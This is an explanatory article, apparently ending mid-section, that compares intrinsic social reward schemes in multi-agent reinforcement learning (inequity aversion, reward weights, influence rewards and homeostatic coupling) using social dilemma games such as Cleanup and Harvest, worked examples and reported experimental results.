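# Intrinsic social rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning compared with homeostatic empathy

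## How a social motive is built into a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where each agent's actions affect the rewards available to the others. An agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to leave food for another agent or to do work that benefits only others, and groups of such agents often get less reward than they could. Researchers have therefore tried adding an intrinsic social reward, a term in each agent's reward that depends on other agents' rewards, states or actions. This term can penalise unequal rewards, give another agent's reward some weight, reward influence over what others do, or depend on the goal another agent seems to have. A more recent proposal,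 homeostatic coupling, gives agents something like a body to maintain and counts a partner's bodily need as part of the agent's own. The evidence for all of these comes from small simulated worlds, mostly grids with a handful of agents and some food.

### Learning from reward

An agent acts one time step at a time. It gets an observation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. If the environment itself pays that number, such as 1 for each apple eaten, it is an extrinsic reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for every available action. Training adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, state the goal in the standard way, as a policy that maximises the expected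 value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. Discounting makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set γ to 0.99. At that value a reward of 1 counts about 0.37 if it arrives a hundred steps from now, and less than 0.01 if it arrives five hundred steps from now. Harm that shows up late in a long episode hardly registers in the sum.

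The formal model for several agents is a Markov game. In each state, all players act at once, their joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives its own reward. Usually each player sees only part of the state. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) let every agent learn independently and treat the others as part of its environment. That environment keeps changing because the others are learning too, so a policy that worked earlier in training may fail later.

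Getting better at the task can make everyone worse off. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents to gather apples that grow back only while other apples remain nearby. Untrained agents moved at random and left plenty of apples unpicked. Once the agents learned to harvest quickly, they depleted the apples, and at the low point they collected less than half as many per episode as they had by acting randomly. Returns recovered only after the agents learned to temporarily remove one another from the game with a beam, which left fewer of them picking at any moment.

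### Social dilemmas, in one move and in many

The standard example of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always gets more by defecting (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), but both get less when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

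Game theorists label the four payoffs R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1), T for the temptation to exploit a cooperator (5) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Leibo and colleagues count a two-player game as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S (so steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other), and players have at least one motive to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S, which gives 2 and 1 for the payoffs above. In Stag Hunt a player defects only out of fear that the partner will, and in Chicken only out of greed. The difference matters when designing a social motive, because a term that makes exploiting a cooperator less rewarding will not stop an agent that defects for fear of being exploited.

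Leaving fish in a lake takes many decisions over time, so a single choice between two buttons models it poorly. In the games Leibo and colleagues study, cooperation is a property of a whole policy and comes in degrees, so the experimenter has to set a threshold. In their Gathering game, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival. Policies that rarely fire count as cooperating, and those that fire often count as defecting. The experimenters then play the policies against each other and fill in the payoff table with long-run returns. If the table satisfies the inequalities above, the game is a sequential social dilemma, meaning a game over many steps in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate.

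For more than two players a table becomes unwieldy. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use a Schelling diagram instead, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Take one player and let ℓ be the number of other players who cooperate. One curve, C(ℓ), shows what the player earns by cooperating and the other, D(ℓ), what it earns by defecting. In terms of these curves, a game with N players is a sequential social dilemma when:

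- everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting, C(N−1) > D(0);
- cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone, C(N−1) > C(0);
- D lies above C when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma gives a diagram with two points on each curve. With no other cooperator, cooperating (C) yields 0 and defecting (D) yields 1; with one, they yield 3 and 5. Defecting yields more in both cases, so the game has both fear and greed, but mutual cooperation still yields more than mutual defection. Hughes and colleagues also call a dilemma *intertemporal* if defecting is the best policy over any sufficiently short horizon and the harm to the group comes later. Discounting future rewards makes these dilemmas in particular hard to learn.

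### Cleanup and Harvest

Two such games are the common test environments. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five players move around a grid, and each sees a 15-by-15-cell window. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1. Any player can fire a fining beam, and a hit subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, while a miss carries no penalty. There are no other extrinsic rewards.

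In Cleanup, apples grow in a field and waste collects in a river some distance away. New waste appears with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at that level. Each episode starts with the river just past this point, so no apples grow until an agent cleans it. Cleaning earns no reward. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* that the cleaning beam has a short range, so a cleaner must leave the apples to the others. This is a public goods dilemma because someone has to give up reward to maintain a resource that everyone shares.

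Harvest, which builds on the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, is a commons dilemma in which agents are tempted to take too much. Whether an apple grows back depends on how many other apples are within two cells. The chance per step is 0.05 with three or more neighbours, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. On average, a spot with three or more neighbours refills in 20 steps and a spot with one neighbour in 200, in an episode of 1000 steps. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains a reward of 1, but no agent can harvest that patch again until the next episode.

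The fine takes fifty apples' worth of reward from the player it hits, and each hit lowers the group's total by 51. A group that fines its members often can therefore eat more apples than another group and still have a lower combined reward. In Perolat and colleagues' version of the environment, the beam only removed its target for 25 steps and did not reduce anyone's score, so returns from the two versions cannot be compared directly.

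Nobody can work out a cooperating policy for these games by hand, so Hughes and colleagues trained policies under changed rules to check that the games are dilemmas. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cooperation. The resulting Schelling diagrams have the shape required of a dilemma, though strictly they describe only the policies trained this way.

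Both games remain in use. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds them and several others in a training pipeline at least fifty times faster than an older test suite's. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of language-model agents on extended versions with hidden rules. None of the eight models tested fully resolved either dilemma.

### Measuring how a group did

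An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode. Perolat and colleagues hold that no single number can adequately describe how well a group with mixed interests is doing, and three of their measures are now commonly used.

Collective return adds up the rewards of all agents. (The published formula also divides by the length of the episode, which changes only the scale.)

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' index of inequality. With Rᵢ for the return of agent i,

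E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The score is 1 when all players' returns are equal. If one of five players takes everything, it is 0.2 rather than 0, so a middling score can mean that returns are quite unequal. The formula also assumes that returns are not negative, but a few fines can make them negative.

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. If they eat steadily through a 1000-step episode, it is near 500, but if they strip the orchard at an even pace in the first 200 steps, it is near 100.

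Collective return alone can be a misleading measure of cooperation. Jaques and colleagues describe runs of Harvest in which one agent never learned to pick apples. The group's total rose because four harvesters deplete the orchard less than five do, not because the agents cooperated. They discarded those runs and, as a further check, also multiplied collective return by equality.

### Adding the social term

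Whatever the motive, the designer ends up handing the learning algorithm a sum:

uᵢ = rᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is agent i's extrinsic reward and mᵢ is its intrinsic social reward, which may be positive or negative. The algorithm receives only uᵢ, so a half-point penalty for out-earning a neighbour has the same effect on training as losing half an apple. But the outcome measures use only rᵢ, so a motive improves a group's scores only if it changes what the agents do.

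An apple gives a homeostatic agent no reward in itself, so the reward has to be computed from the agent's internal state. Yoshida and Man give each agent an internal energy level and a drive, which measures how far the energy is from its set point. The reward is the decrease in drive from one time step to the next, multiplied by a fixed scale. Homeostatic coupling adds the partner's drive, multiplied by a weight w, to the agent's own drive. The reward therefore splits into an own part and a social part, as in the formula above.

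An obvious alternative is to give every agent the group's total reward. Hughes and colleagues don't do this, partly because they want to explain how individuals come to act for others, and a shared reward builds that in from the start. In practice, it is also hard for an agent to learn from a shared total what its own action contributed, and this gets harder as the number of agents grows.

The motives require different information about other agents. Inequity aversion and weights on others' rewards require access to those rewards, and Hughes and colleagues let every agent see a smoothed record of each player's rewards at every step. Jaques and colleagues think this assumption may be unrealistic. Their influence reward requires only other agents' actions and an estimate of how another agent would have acted if the influencer had acted differently. In their simplest version, that estimate comes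 directly from the other agent's policy network, while in a later version each agent learns to predict the others' actions by watching them. Sympathy based on inferred wants also relies on observed behaviour, but the agent uses it to work out what the other agent wants.

Homeostatic coupling requires access to the partner's internal state. In Yoshida and Man's first experiments, the simulator supplies this state to the agent. In later experiments, the agent must infer it from the partner's outward "expression", a list of five numbers generated from the partner's energy. The agent learns to decode its own expressions, then applies the same decoder to its partner's. This assumes that both bodies express energy in the same way.

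A partner's energy can enter an agent's observations, its reward, or both. In what Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy, the agent observes the partner's energy but gets no reward for raising it. In what they call affective empathy, or coupling alone, the agent's reward depends on the partner's energy, which the agent doesn't observe. It therefore has a reason to help but no direct way to tell when the partner needs help.

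### One item of food, two hungry agents

The motives can be compared on the same numbers in a small example. Its quantities come from a grid world by Yoshida and Man, which is based on experiments with capuchin monkeys sharing food through a mesh. One agent, the giver, holds a single item of food, and its partner has no other access to food. The set point for energy is 0, and an item adds 0.1 to the energy of whoever eats it. The giver's energy starts at −0.2 and the partner's at −0.6. Drive is the square of the distance from the set point, so it starts at 0.04 for the giver and 0.36 for the partner. The giver can eat the item or pass it to the partner, who eats whatever it gets. For simplicity, the example omits the small amount of energy that both agents burn on every step.

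Motives based only on rewards do not use energy levels. Each item eaten counts as a reward of 1 for the agent that eats it. Earlier rewards also matter, and the giver has already eaten one item and the partner none.

| | Giver's energy | Partner's energy | Items eaten, giver and partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | −0.2 | −0.6 | 1 and 0 |
| Giver eats | −0.1 | −0.6 | 2 and 0 |
| Giver passes | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1 and 1 |

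Without a social term, the giver eats, since passing brings it neither energy nor reward. This case is not a social dilemma, because the partner has no move to make and the pair eats exactly one more item either way. Any preference for passing must therefore come from the added motive. The table alone does not determine the influence reward, which depends on how the partner's next action changes with the giver's choice and so requires a further assumption about the partner's behaviour.

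## Homeostatic coupling, in which a partner's need counts as one's own

Homeostatic coupling builds on an idea from neuroscience, that an agent is rewarded for meeting its own bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's physical condition as a list of regulated quantities, such as glucose level and body temperature, each with a set point. They define drive as a combination of the distances from all the set points, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces drive. This is a mathematical version of psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, the leading theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

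### Reward as a fall in drive

Written as a formula, the reward that Yoshida and Man use is

rₜ₊₁ = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where D is the drive and β the fixed scale. The reward is zero whenever the drive stays the same, however hungry the agent is. A starving agent therefore pays no penalty for being in that state, because it paid the penalty on the way down.

Two of the three environments use the squared drive from the example of the two hungry agents. If an item of food adds 0.1 to an agent's energy, eating it lowers the drive of an agent at −0.6 by 0.11, from 0.36 to 0.25. At −0.2, the same item lowers the drive by only 0.03. At −0.05, the drive doesn't change, because the agent moves from 0.05 below the set point to 0.05 above it. At any higher energy, eating brings a negative reward. If the agent's energy is d below the set point, the reward for eating an item is 0.2d − 0.01 before scaling.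 Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and they predict that a meal large enough to overshoot the set point loses value.

There are other ways to turn a drive into a reward. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several reward definitions from earlier work, using an agent that had to control a simulated body, and found that the difference in drive worked best.

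### Adding the partner's drive

For a coupled agent, the D in the reward formula is a sum:

D = D_self + w × D_partner

Yoshida and Man set w to 0.5 in all their experiments, so a meal for the partner earns the agent half of the partner's own homeostatic reward for it. This makes w look like a reward weight, though whether coupling is anything more than a reward weight is a separate question. Keramati and Gutkin had left social rewards as an open problem for their theory, since no regulated quantity in the body corresponds to them. With coupling, the partner's body supplies such a quantity, so the agent's own body doesn't need one.

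When the giver is at −0.2 and its partner is at −0.6, eating the item is worth 0.03 to the giver. Passing it lowers the partner's drive by 0.11, which the giver weights by w = 0.5, so passing is worth 0.055 and the giver passes. The two options are equal when w is about 0.27 (0.03 / 0.11), and below that weight the giver eats the item.

If more food arrives, the giver passes a second item (worth 0.045) and a third (0.035). The partner is then at −0.3 and a fourth item would be worth only 0.025, so the giver eats it instead. At w = 0.5, the giver passes food whenever the partner's shortfall is greater than 2d − 0.05, where d is the giver's own shortfall, so the partner has to be roughly twice as hungry as the giver.

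These calculations assume that the giver knows its partner's energy. Suppose instead that it knows only that the partner is equally likely to be at 0 or −0.6. Passing food to a partner at 0 raises the partner's drive by 0.01, so the average value of passing is 0.5 × (0.11 − 0.01)/2 = 0.025. This is less than the 0.03 from eating, so the giver does best to eat every time, even though its partner is badly in need half the time. A coupled giver that can see the partner's energy passes the food when the partner is at −0.6 and eats it when the partner is at 0. If w is 0, the giver always eats, even when it can see the partner's energy.

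### Food sharing

Yoshida and Man first reported the main experiments in a 2024 workshop paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. Their 2025 paper uses the same environments and conditions, reports the same pattern of results, and adds a method for inferring the partner's state. Because the second paper is not an independent replication of the first, the two count as one body of evidence.

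The four conditions cover every combination of observing the partner's energy and being coupled to it.

| Condition | Giver observes partner's energy | Partner's drive enters giver's reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No helping |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | No helping |
| Affective | No | Yes | Helps, with little regard to timing |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Helps, mostly when the partner needs it |

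Each condition has 20 training runs in each environment. All runs use the same learning algorithm and the same basic network design, with some memory of earlier steps. Success means that both agents stay alive through a long episode.

In the simplest environment, food sharing, each agent's energy is either High or Low. A High agent becomes Low with probability 0.1 per step and stays Low until it eats. At every step, the giver either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes the food, which sets its partner's energy to High. The partner has no actions. An episode can run for 2,000 steps but ends early if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

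Because there are only two states, the drive takes a different form here, −ln P, where P expresses how desirable a state is (0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low). Keramati and Gutkin had proposed interpreting drive this way, as a measure of how unlikely a healthy organism is to be in a given state. The drive is 0.05 in the High state and 3.00 in the Low state, so recovering from Low to High lowers it by about 2.94.

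A selfish giver does best to eat at every step, because eating keeps it High for certain, while passing carries a one-in-ten chance of becoming Low. If it always eats, its partner turns Low after ten steps on average, and the episode ends after an average of ten more. With coupling, the partner's recovery is worth 1.47 to the giver. If both agents are Low, the giver should still eat first, because its own recovery is worth twice as much. If only the partner is Low, passing gains the giver 1.47 immediately, against an expected loss of about 0.29 from the risk to its own energy.

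Givers in the "none" condition rarely passed food, and their episodes did not get longer over training. Givers in the "cognitive" condition did no better, although they could see exactly when the partner was Low. Episodes became long in both coupled conditions.

The two coupled conditions differed in how the giver helped. The affective giver passed food very often. Yoshida and Man interpret this as a strategy of oversupply, in which the giver keeps the partner well fed because it can't tell when the partner is hungry. The full giver passed more selectively, and when the partner was Low, it passed more often than givers in any other condition. By that measure, the affective giver looks no more helpful than a selfish one, but probably only because its partner was so seldom Low.

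### Carrying food, and rescuing a partner

The second environment is a five-position corridor. The partner cannot leave the left end, and the food is at the right end. To help, the giver has to pick up a food item, walk four steps to the partner, hand it over and walk four steps back, which takes ten steps. Each agent loses 0.003 energy per step, and each item adds 0.1. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so overfeeding can also end it.

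In this corridor, a round trip uses only 0.03 of the giver's energy, and food never runs out at the right end. Each agent needs an item about every 33 steps, and the giver can make one delivery and eat one meal of its own in 12 steps. Even so, givers in the none and cognitive conditions did not learn to help, and episodes stayed short. The coupled givers learned to help, but the affective ones again delivered food without much regard to need. Their partners received food at widely varying energy levels, and the partners' drive fluctuated a good deal.

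In the third environment, a continuous two-dimensional field, both agents can move, eat and pass food to each other when they are close enough. Each uses 0.001 of energy per step, and an agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can no longer move. While both can move, each also has a 0.0005 probability per step of an accident that sets its energy to −0.7 and immobilises it. The immobilised agent then has about 300 steps before its energy reaches −1 and the episode ends. This is the only one of the three environments in which a depleted agent becomes less able to look after itself, a property that Yoshida and Man call vulnerability and consider essential to a homeostatic agent.

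Each food item in the field adds 0.3 in the workshop paper but 0.1 in the later one, which affects how hard a rescue is. At 0.3, one delivery gets an immobile agent moving again at almost any point before it starves, but at 0.1, one is enough only in the first hundred steps or so. In both papers, the agents learned to help each other only with coupling. In one episode with affective coupling, an agent fetched a pellet for its immobile partner, which could then move again.

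The two agents in the field share one network and learn from each other's experience, so they are not independent learners settling into cooperation. Selfish agents did not learn to help each other there, even though any of them might need rescuing later. Discounting explains much of this. An agent's own accident lies about 2,000 steps ahead on average, and at γ = 0.99 a rescue at such an uncertain time is worth only about 5% of its undiscounted value. A selfish partner would also have no reason to carry out the rescue.

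### Why the shared ending did not motivate selfish agents

In all three environments, the partner's death also ends the episode for the giver, so a selfish giver might seem to have a good reason to keep its partner alive and go on earning reward. If so, it is odd that the cognitive givers let the partner die even though they could see it starving.

The reward explains this. In food sharing, it is the fall in the logarithmic drive. In the corridor and the field, it is the fall in squared energy, with β = 100. None of the three environments adds a bonus for staying alive or a penalty for dying. An agent is rewarded only for reducing its drive, and the drive can fall only by a limited amount.

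The algebra makes this exact. Leave out β and add up the discounted rewards over an episode of n steps:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ)

Without discounting (γ = 1), every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, leaving D₀ − Dₙ. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. With γ below 1 the cancellation is incomplete, and collecting the terms gives

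D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Dₙ₋₁) − γⁿ⁻¹Dₙ

Keramati and Gutkin derive this result for paths that end at the set point, where Dₙ is zero, so the last term vanishes. They use it to show that maximising discounted reward and minimising discounted drive are equivalent. The middle term, which has a factor of 0.01 at γ = 0.99, rewards an agent for reaching the set point early and staying near it.

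The total can never exceed D₀, however long the episode lasts, which matters for the question of survival. An agent that starts with a drive of 0.04, reaches its set point in one step and stays there earns 0.04 whether the episode runs for 300 steps or 3,000.

The end of an episode affects an agent's return exactly as if its drive stayed at its last value forever. The value of continuing is therefore the present drive minus a weighted average of future drives. In food sharing, a selfish giver eats at every step, so its drive would stay at 0.05 and the value of continuing is zero. In the corridor, a giver can keep its drive at or below 0.0025 by eating whenever its energy falls to −0.05. The value of continuing is then at most 0.0025, less than a tenth of what the giver in the example gains from one meal. If the corridor giver's energy is exactly at the set point, the value is slightly negative,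 because its drive can only rise.

As an agent's own energy falls towards −1, its drive climbs towards 1 and it loses reward at every step, so it learns to avoid starving without any bonus for survival. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) shows this with a single agent that has to find food at one of three places, with the food occasionally moving. Its reward is again 100 times the fall in squared energy, minus a small penalty for every action other than resting. Agents that received their latest action and reward as inputs soon survived for the full 2,000 steps. A selfish giver has no comparable warning of its partner's death, because its own drive may be close to zero right up to the step at which the episode ends.

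The failure of the cognitive condition is therefore less surprising than it first looks. The partner's energy affects the giver's reward only by ending the episode, and the giver loses almost nothing when that happens, so information about the partner was bound to be of little use. The experiments confirm that the agents learn what the reward implies, but they cannot show that observation is never enough under other rewards. With a small bonus for every step survived, a selfish giver would have had a reason to keep its partner alive, and seeing the partner's energy would have helped it do so. A reward of −D at every step would have had the opposite effect, because every extra step with any hunger would lower the giver's total. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) removes the possible incentive by letting the episode continue after the partner dies, and finds the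 same contrast between observing and coupling in a hand-built controller.

For a coupled giver, too, the length of the episode is a by-product. The giver receives reward each time the partner's drive falls. Because that drive rises as the partner starves, the giver loses reward well before the episode ends. A partner that goes from its set point to −1 adds 0.5 to the combined drive.

### Inferring a partner's energy from its expressions

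Yoshida and Man repeated the food-sharing and corridor experiments with the partner's energy hidden, so the giver could judge it only from the partner's expression. An expression consists of five numbers, which a small network computes from an agent's energy. The network's weights are random, fixed, and the same for both agents.

The self-decoder is a second small network that the giver trains on its own expressions, minimising the average squared error between the network's output and the giver's true energy. The giver applies it to the partner's expression to estimate the partner's energy. The square of that estimate is an estimate of the partner's drive, and half of it goes into the giver's combined drive.

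The method needs no labelled examples of the partner's hunger, but it relies on the shared expression network. The giver would misread a partner that expresses hunger differently, and might misread one much hungrier than the giver has ever been, because the decoder learns only from energy levels the giver has experienced. The giver's reward also no longer includes the partner's true energy, so the giver would feed a partner that only looked hungry just as readily as one that was.

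With a trained decoder, the earlier pattern returned in both environments. Givers learned to help in the affective and full conditions but not in the cognitive condition. For the corridor, Yoshida and Man also tested an untrained decoder with random initial weights. In the cognitive and full conditions, they tested givers that observed the partner's raw expression and givers that observed the energy decoded from it. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs. Affective givers observe neither, so they have one figure for each kind of decoder.

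| Giver observes | Decoder | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw expression | Trained | 356 ± 29 | 2147 ± 558 | 2625 ± 499 |
| Decoded energy | Trained | 342 ± 36 | | 2812 ± 368 |
| Raw expression | Untrained | 368 ± 31 | 1628 ± 795 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Decoded energy | Untrained | 295 ± 26 | | 1182 ± 791 |

The cognitive figures are close to what starvation alone would produce. If a partner starts at its set point and never eats, its state falls by 0.003 per step and reaches −1 after about 333 steps. Seeing the partner's state, raw or decoded, made no appreciable difference to how long the partner lived.

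The gap between these figures and those for coupling with a trained decoder is very large, but several smaller differences are uncertain. The full condition has higher averages than the affective one, but the intervals overlap, so we cannot conclude from the table that observing the partner prolongs survival when the agents are already coupled. The timing of the help is better evidence that observation matters. Whether the giver sees the raw expression or the decoded energy does not seem to matter, presumably because the network that chooses the giver's actions can learn to interpret the five numbers by itself.

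Training the decoder clearly helped in the full condition, where survival more than doubled. The benefit is less certain in the affective condition because the intervals for trained and untrained decoders overlap widely.

Coupled pairs with untrained decoders survived three to five times as long as the cognitive pairs, even though a decoder with random weights does not estimate the partner's energy. Yoshida and Man had not expected this result and saw nothing like it in food sharing. They suggest that it may be related to energy being a continuous quantity in the corridor, but they leave the explanation to further work.

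Perhaps a random decoder sometimes supplies a set point that is wrong but good enough. Its output still varies with the partner's energy, and the giver earns reward by bringing that output closer to zero. If the output is near zero when the partner's energy is −0.3, for example, the giver will learn to keep the partner at about −0.3, which is hungry but alive. With other random weights, the output would give the giver no reason to feed the partner. A mixture of these two kinds of run would fit the very wide confidence intervals in the last two rows. It would not fully explain the food-sharing results, though, where a random decoder should also rank High above Low in some runs.

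## Weights on other agents' rewards

The simplest way to make an agent care about others is to add their rewards to its own, multiplied by a weight:

uᵢ = rᵢ + η Σⱼ rⱼ

The sum runs over all the other agents, and the reward weight η is what one unit of another agent's reward is worth to agent i. At η = 0 the agent is selfish, and at η = 1 it maximises the group's total reward. Above 1 it would rather see another agent eat an apple than eat it itself, and a negative weight makes it spiteful. Weighted sums of one's own and another's payoff are much older than reinforcement learning, and Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017) trace them back to the 1880s in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*.

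For two players, Powers and colleagues write the weights as a matrix, which allows each player to have a different attitude:

u₁ = λ₁₁r₁ + λ₁₂r₂

u₂ = λ₂₁r₁ + λ₂₂r₂

Setting λ₁₁ and λ₂₂ to 1 and the other two entries to η gives the formula above. If an agent puts positive weight on its own payoff, only the ratio of its two weights matters, because multiplying all its rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Some designers make the two weights sum to 1. An agent that puts 0.6 on its own reward and 0.4 on its partner's has the same preferences as one with η = 2/3.

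### The prisoner's dilemma with a weight

With the payoffs from the introduction (5, 3, 1 and 0), a weighted agent playing the prisoner's dilemma faces these values:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3η | 5η |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + η |

Against a defector, cooperating is better when 5η > 1 + η, which means η > 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better when 3 + 3η > 5, which means η > 2/3. An agent with a weight above 2/3 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does.

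Each threshold is the reward an agent loses by cooperating divided by the reward its partner gains. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 and its partner gains 4, while an agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 and its partner gains 3. In the general notation, the thresholds are (P − S)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), whose numerators are fear and greed respectively. Powers and colleagues derive the second threshold and show that if both players' weights exceed it, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player gains by changing its action alone.

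Between the two thresholds, the agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. At η = 0.5, cooperating with a defector is worth 2.5 and defecting is worth 1.5, but cooperating with a cooperator is worth 4.5 and defecting is worth 5. These payoffs make the dilemma a game of Chicken. Moderate concern for others can therefore produce a stable but very unequal outcome. If two such agents meet, one ends up cooperating and the other defecting, and neither gains by switching. The cooperator receives no reward of its own, and the pair's total is 5, compared with 6 if both cooperated.

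*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses the required weight to measure how severe a dilemma is. Agents exchange a fixed share of their rewards, and the self-interest level is the largest share they can keep while still resolving the dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 60%, since keeping 60% and passing on 40% gives the ratio of 2/3. Games played over many steps have no such formula, so the method starts with agents trained to be selfish and gradually increases the exchange until their policies change to collective behaviour.

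### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

A weight can also help in a Stag Hunt, where the only reason not to cooperate is fear that the other agent won't. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether a designer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's payoff, should still give it a weight on its partner's reward. In their basic game, two agents that hunt together get 2 each, an agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does, and an agent that hunts alone gets a lower payoff that the experimenters varied.

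Suppose hunting alone gives a reward of −2. A selfish agent should then hunt only if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability of at least 3/4. With η = 1, this threshold falls to 3/8, because the agent now also counts the partner's loss if it forages and leaves the partner to hunt alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any game of this kind, making either player care more about the other's reward enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. With enough concern for each other, they end up hunting from any uncertain starting beliefs, though in this example that requires agents to ignore their own rewards altogether.

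In the experiments, agents were either selfish or prosocial (η = 1). With two players, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, although even two didn't guarantee that the pair would hunt. With five players, the benefit depended on which agents played each other. When four agents each played only with a central fifth, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt, but a single prosocial agent had little effect when everyone played with everyone.

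In another five-player game, each agent chose how much effort to put in, and the payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial. A likely reason is that extra effort helps the others only when it comes from the one agent doing the least. Extra effort from anyone else lowers that agent's own payoff without raising the others' payoffs, so no weight on others' rewards can make it worthwhile.

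Peysakhovich and Lerer then tested prosocial rewards in games on a 5-by-5 grid and in a modified version of the video game Pong. The rewards helped here too, but unevenly. In a game in which plants were worth more to both agents if left to ripen, one prosocial agent was enough to bring some benefit, because an agent that waits makes it easy for its partner to discover that waiting brings more reward. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag moved towards the nearest agent, so early in training that agent tended to meet it alone and learned to avoid it.

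All this depends on the partner being able to learn. If the partner keeps foraging regardless, a selfish agent does better than a prosocial one. In a true social dilemma, the partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

### High totals and agents with nothing

Jaques and colleagues trained five agents with this reward in Cleanup and Harvest to compare with their own method. They searched values of η from 0 to 2 and got the best collective return at 0.85 in both games. They also varied other training settings in the same search, so 0.85 is the value from their best run, not a precise optimum. These agents earned more as a group than selfish ones.

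But the agents' returns were very unequal. Across the whole search in Cleanup, Jaques and colleagues found no solution with a collective return above 20 in which all five agents had a return above zero. Some agents never received any reward.

The weighted sum counts an apple the same whether the agent that eats it already has a hundred or none. At η = 0.85, a cleaner that gives up one apple so that the others can eat two more gains 0.7 in reward, and it gains the same amount each time it does this, however little it has eaten itself. Once some agents have become good at cleaning and others at harvesting, taking turns earns them no extra reward.

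Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with two agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time. They compared selfish agents with agents that both received the average of the two rewards, and ran each kind ten times. In all twenty runs one agent cleaned and the other harvested, so sharing the reward did not create the division of labour. Sharing made the cleaner work more and eat less. The pair's total rose from about 120 to 180 per episode, while equality fell from 0.34 to 0.06, on a version of the scale where 0 means one agent gets everything.

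Their own method changes the form of the sum. It puts a weight of 0.3 on an agent's own return and 0.7 on the other's, and combines the two as

u = (0.3 R_selfᵖ + 0.7 R_otherᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum, and lower values favour balanced returns. When Wei and colleagues lowered p from 1 to −0.2 in Cleanup, total cleaning hardly changed, but the agents divided both the cleaning and the apples more equally. This is fairly good evidence that the inequality comes from adding rewards linearly, and not from caring about others as such.

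### Credit assignment and lazy agents

Setting η = 1 often doesn't give the highest total reward, even though every agent then maximises exactly that total, partly because it is hard for agents to learn from a shared total what their own actions contributed.

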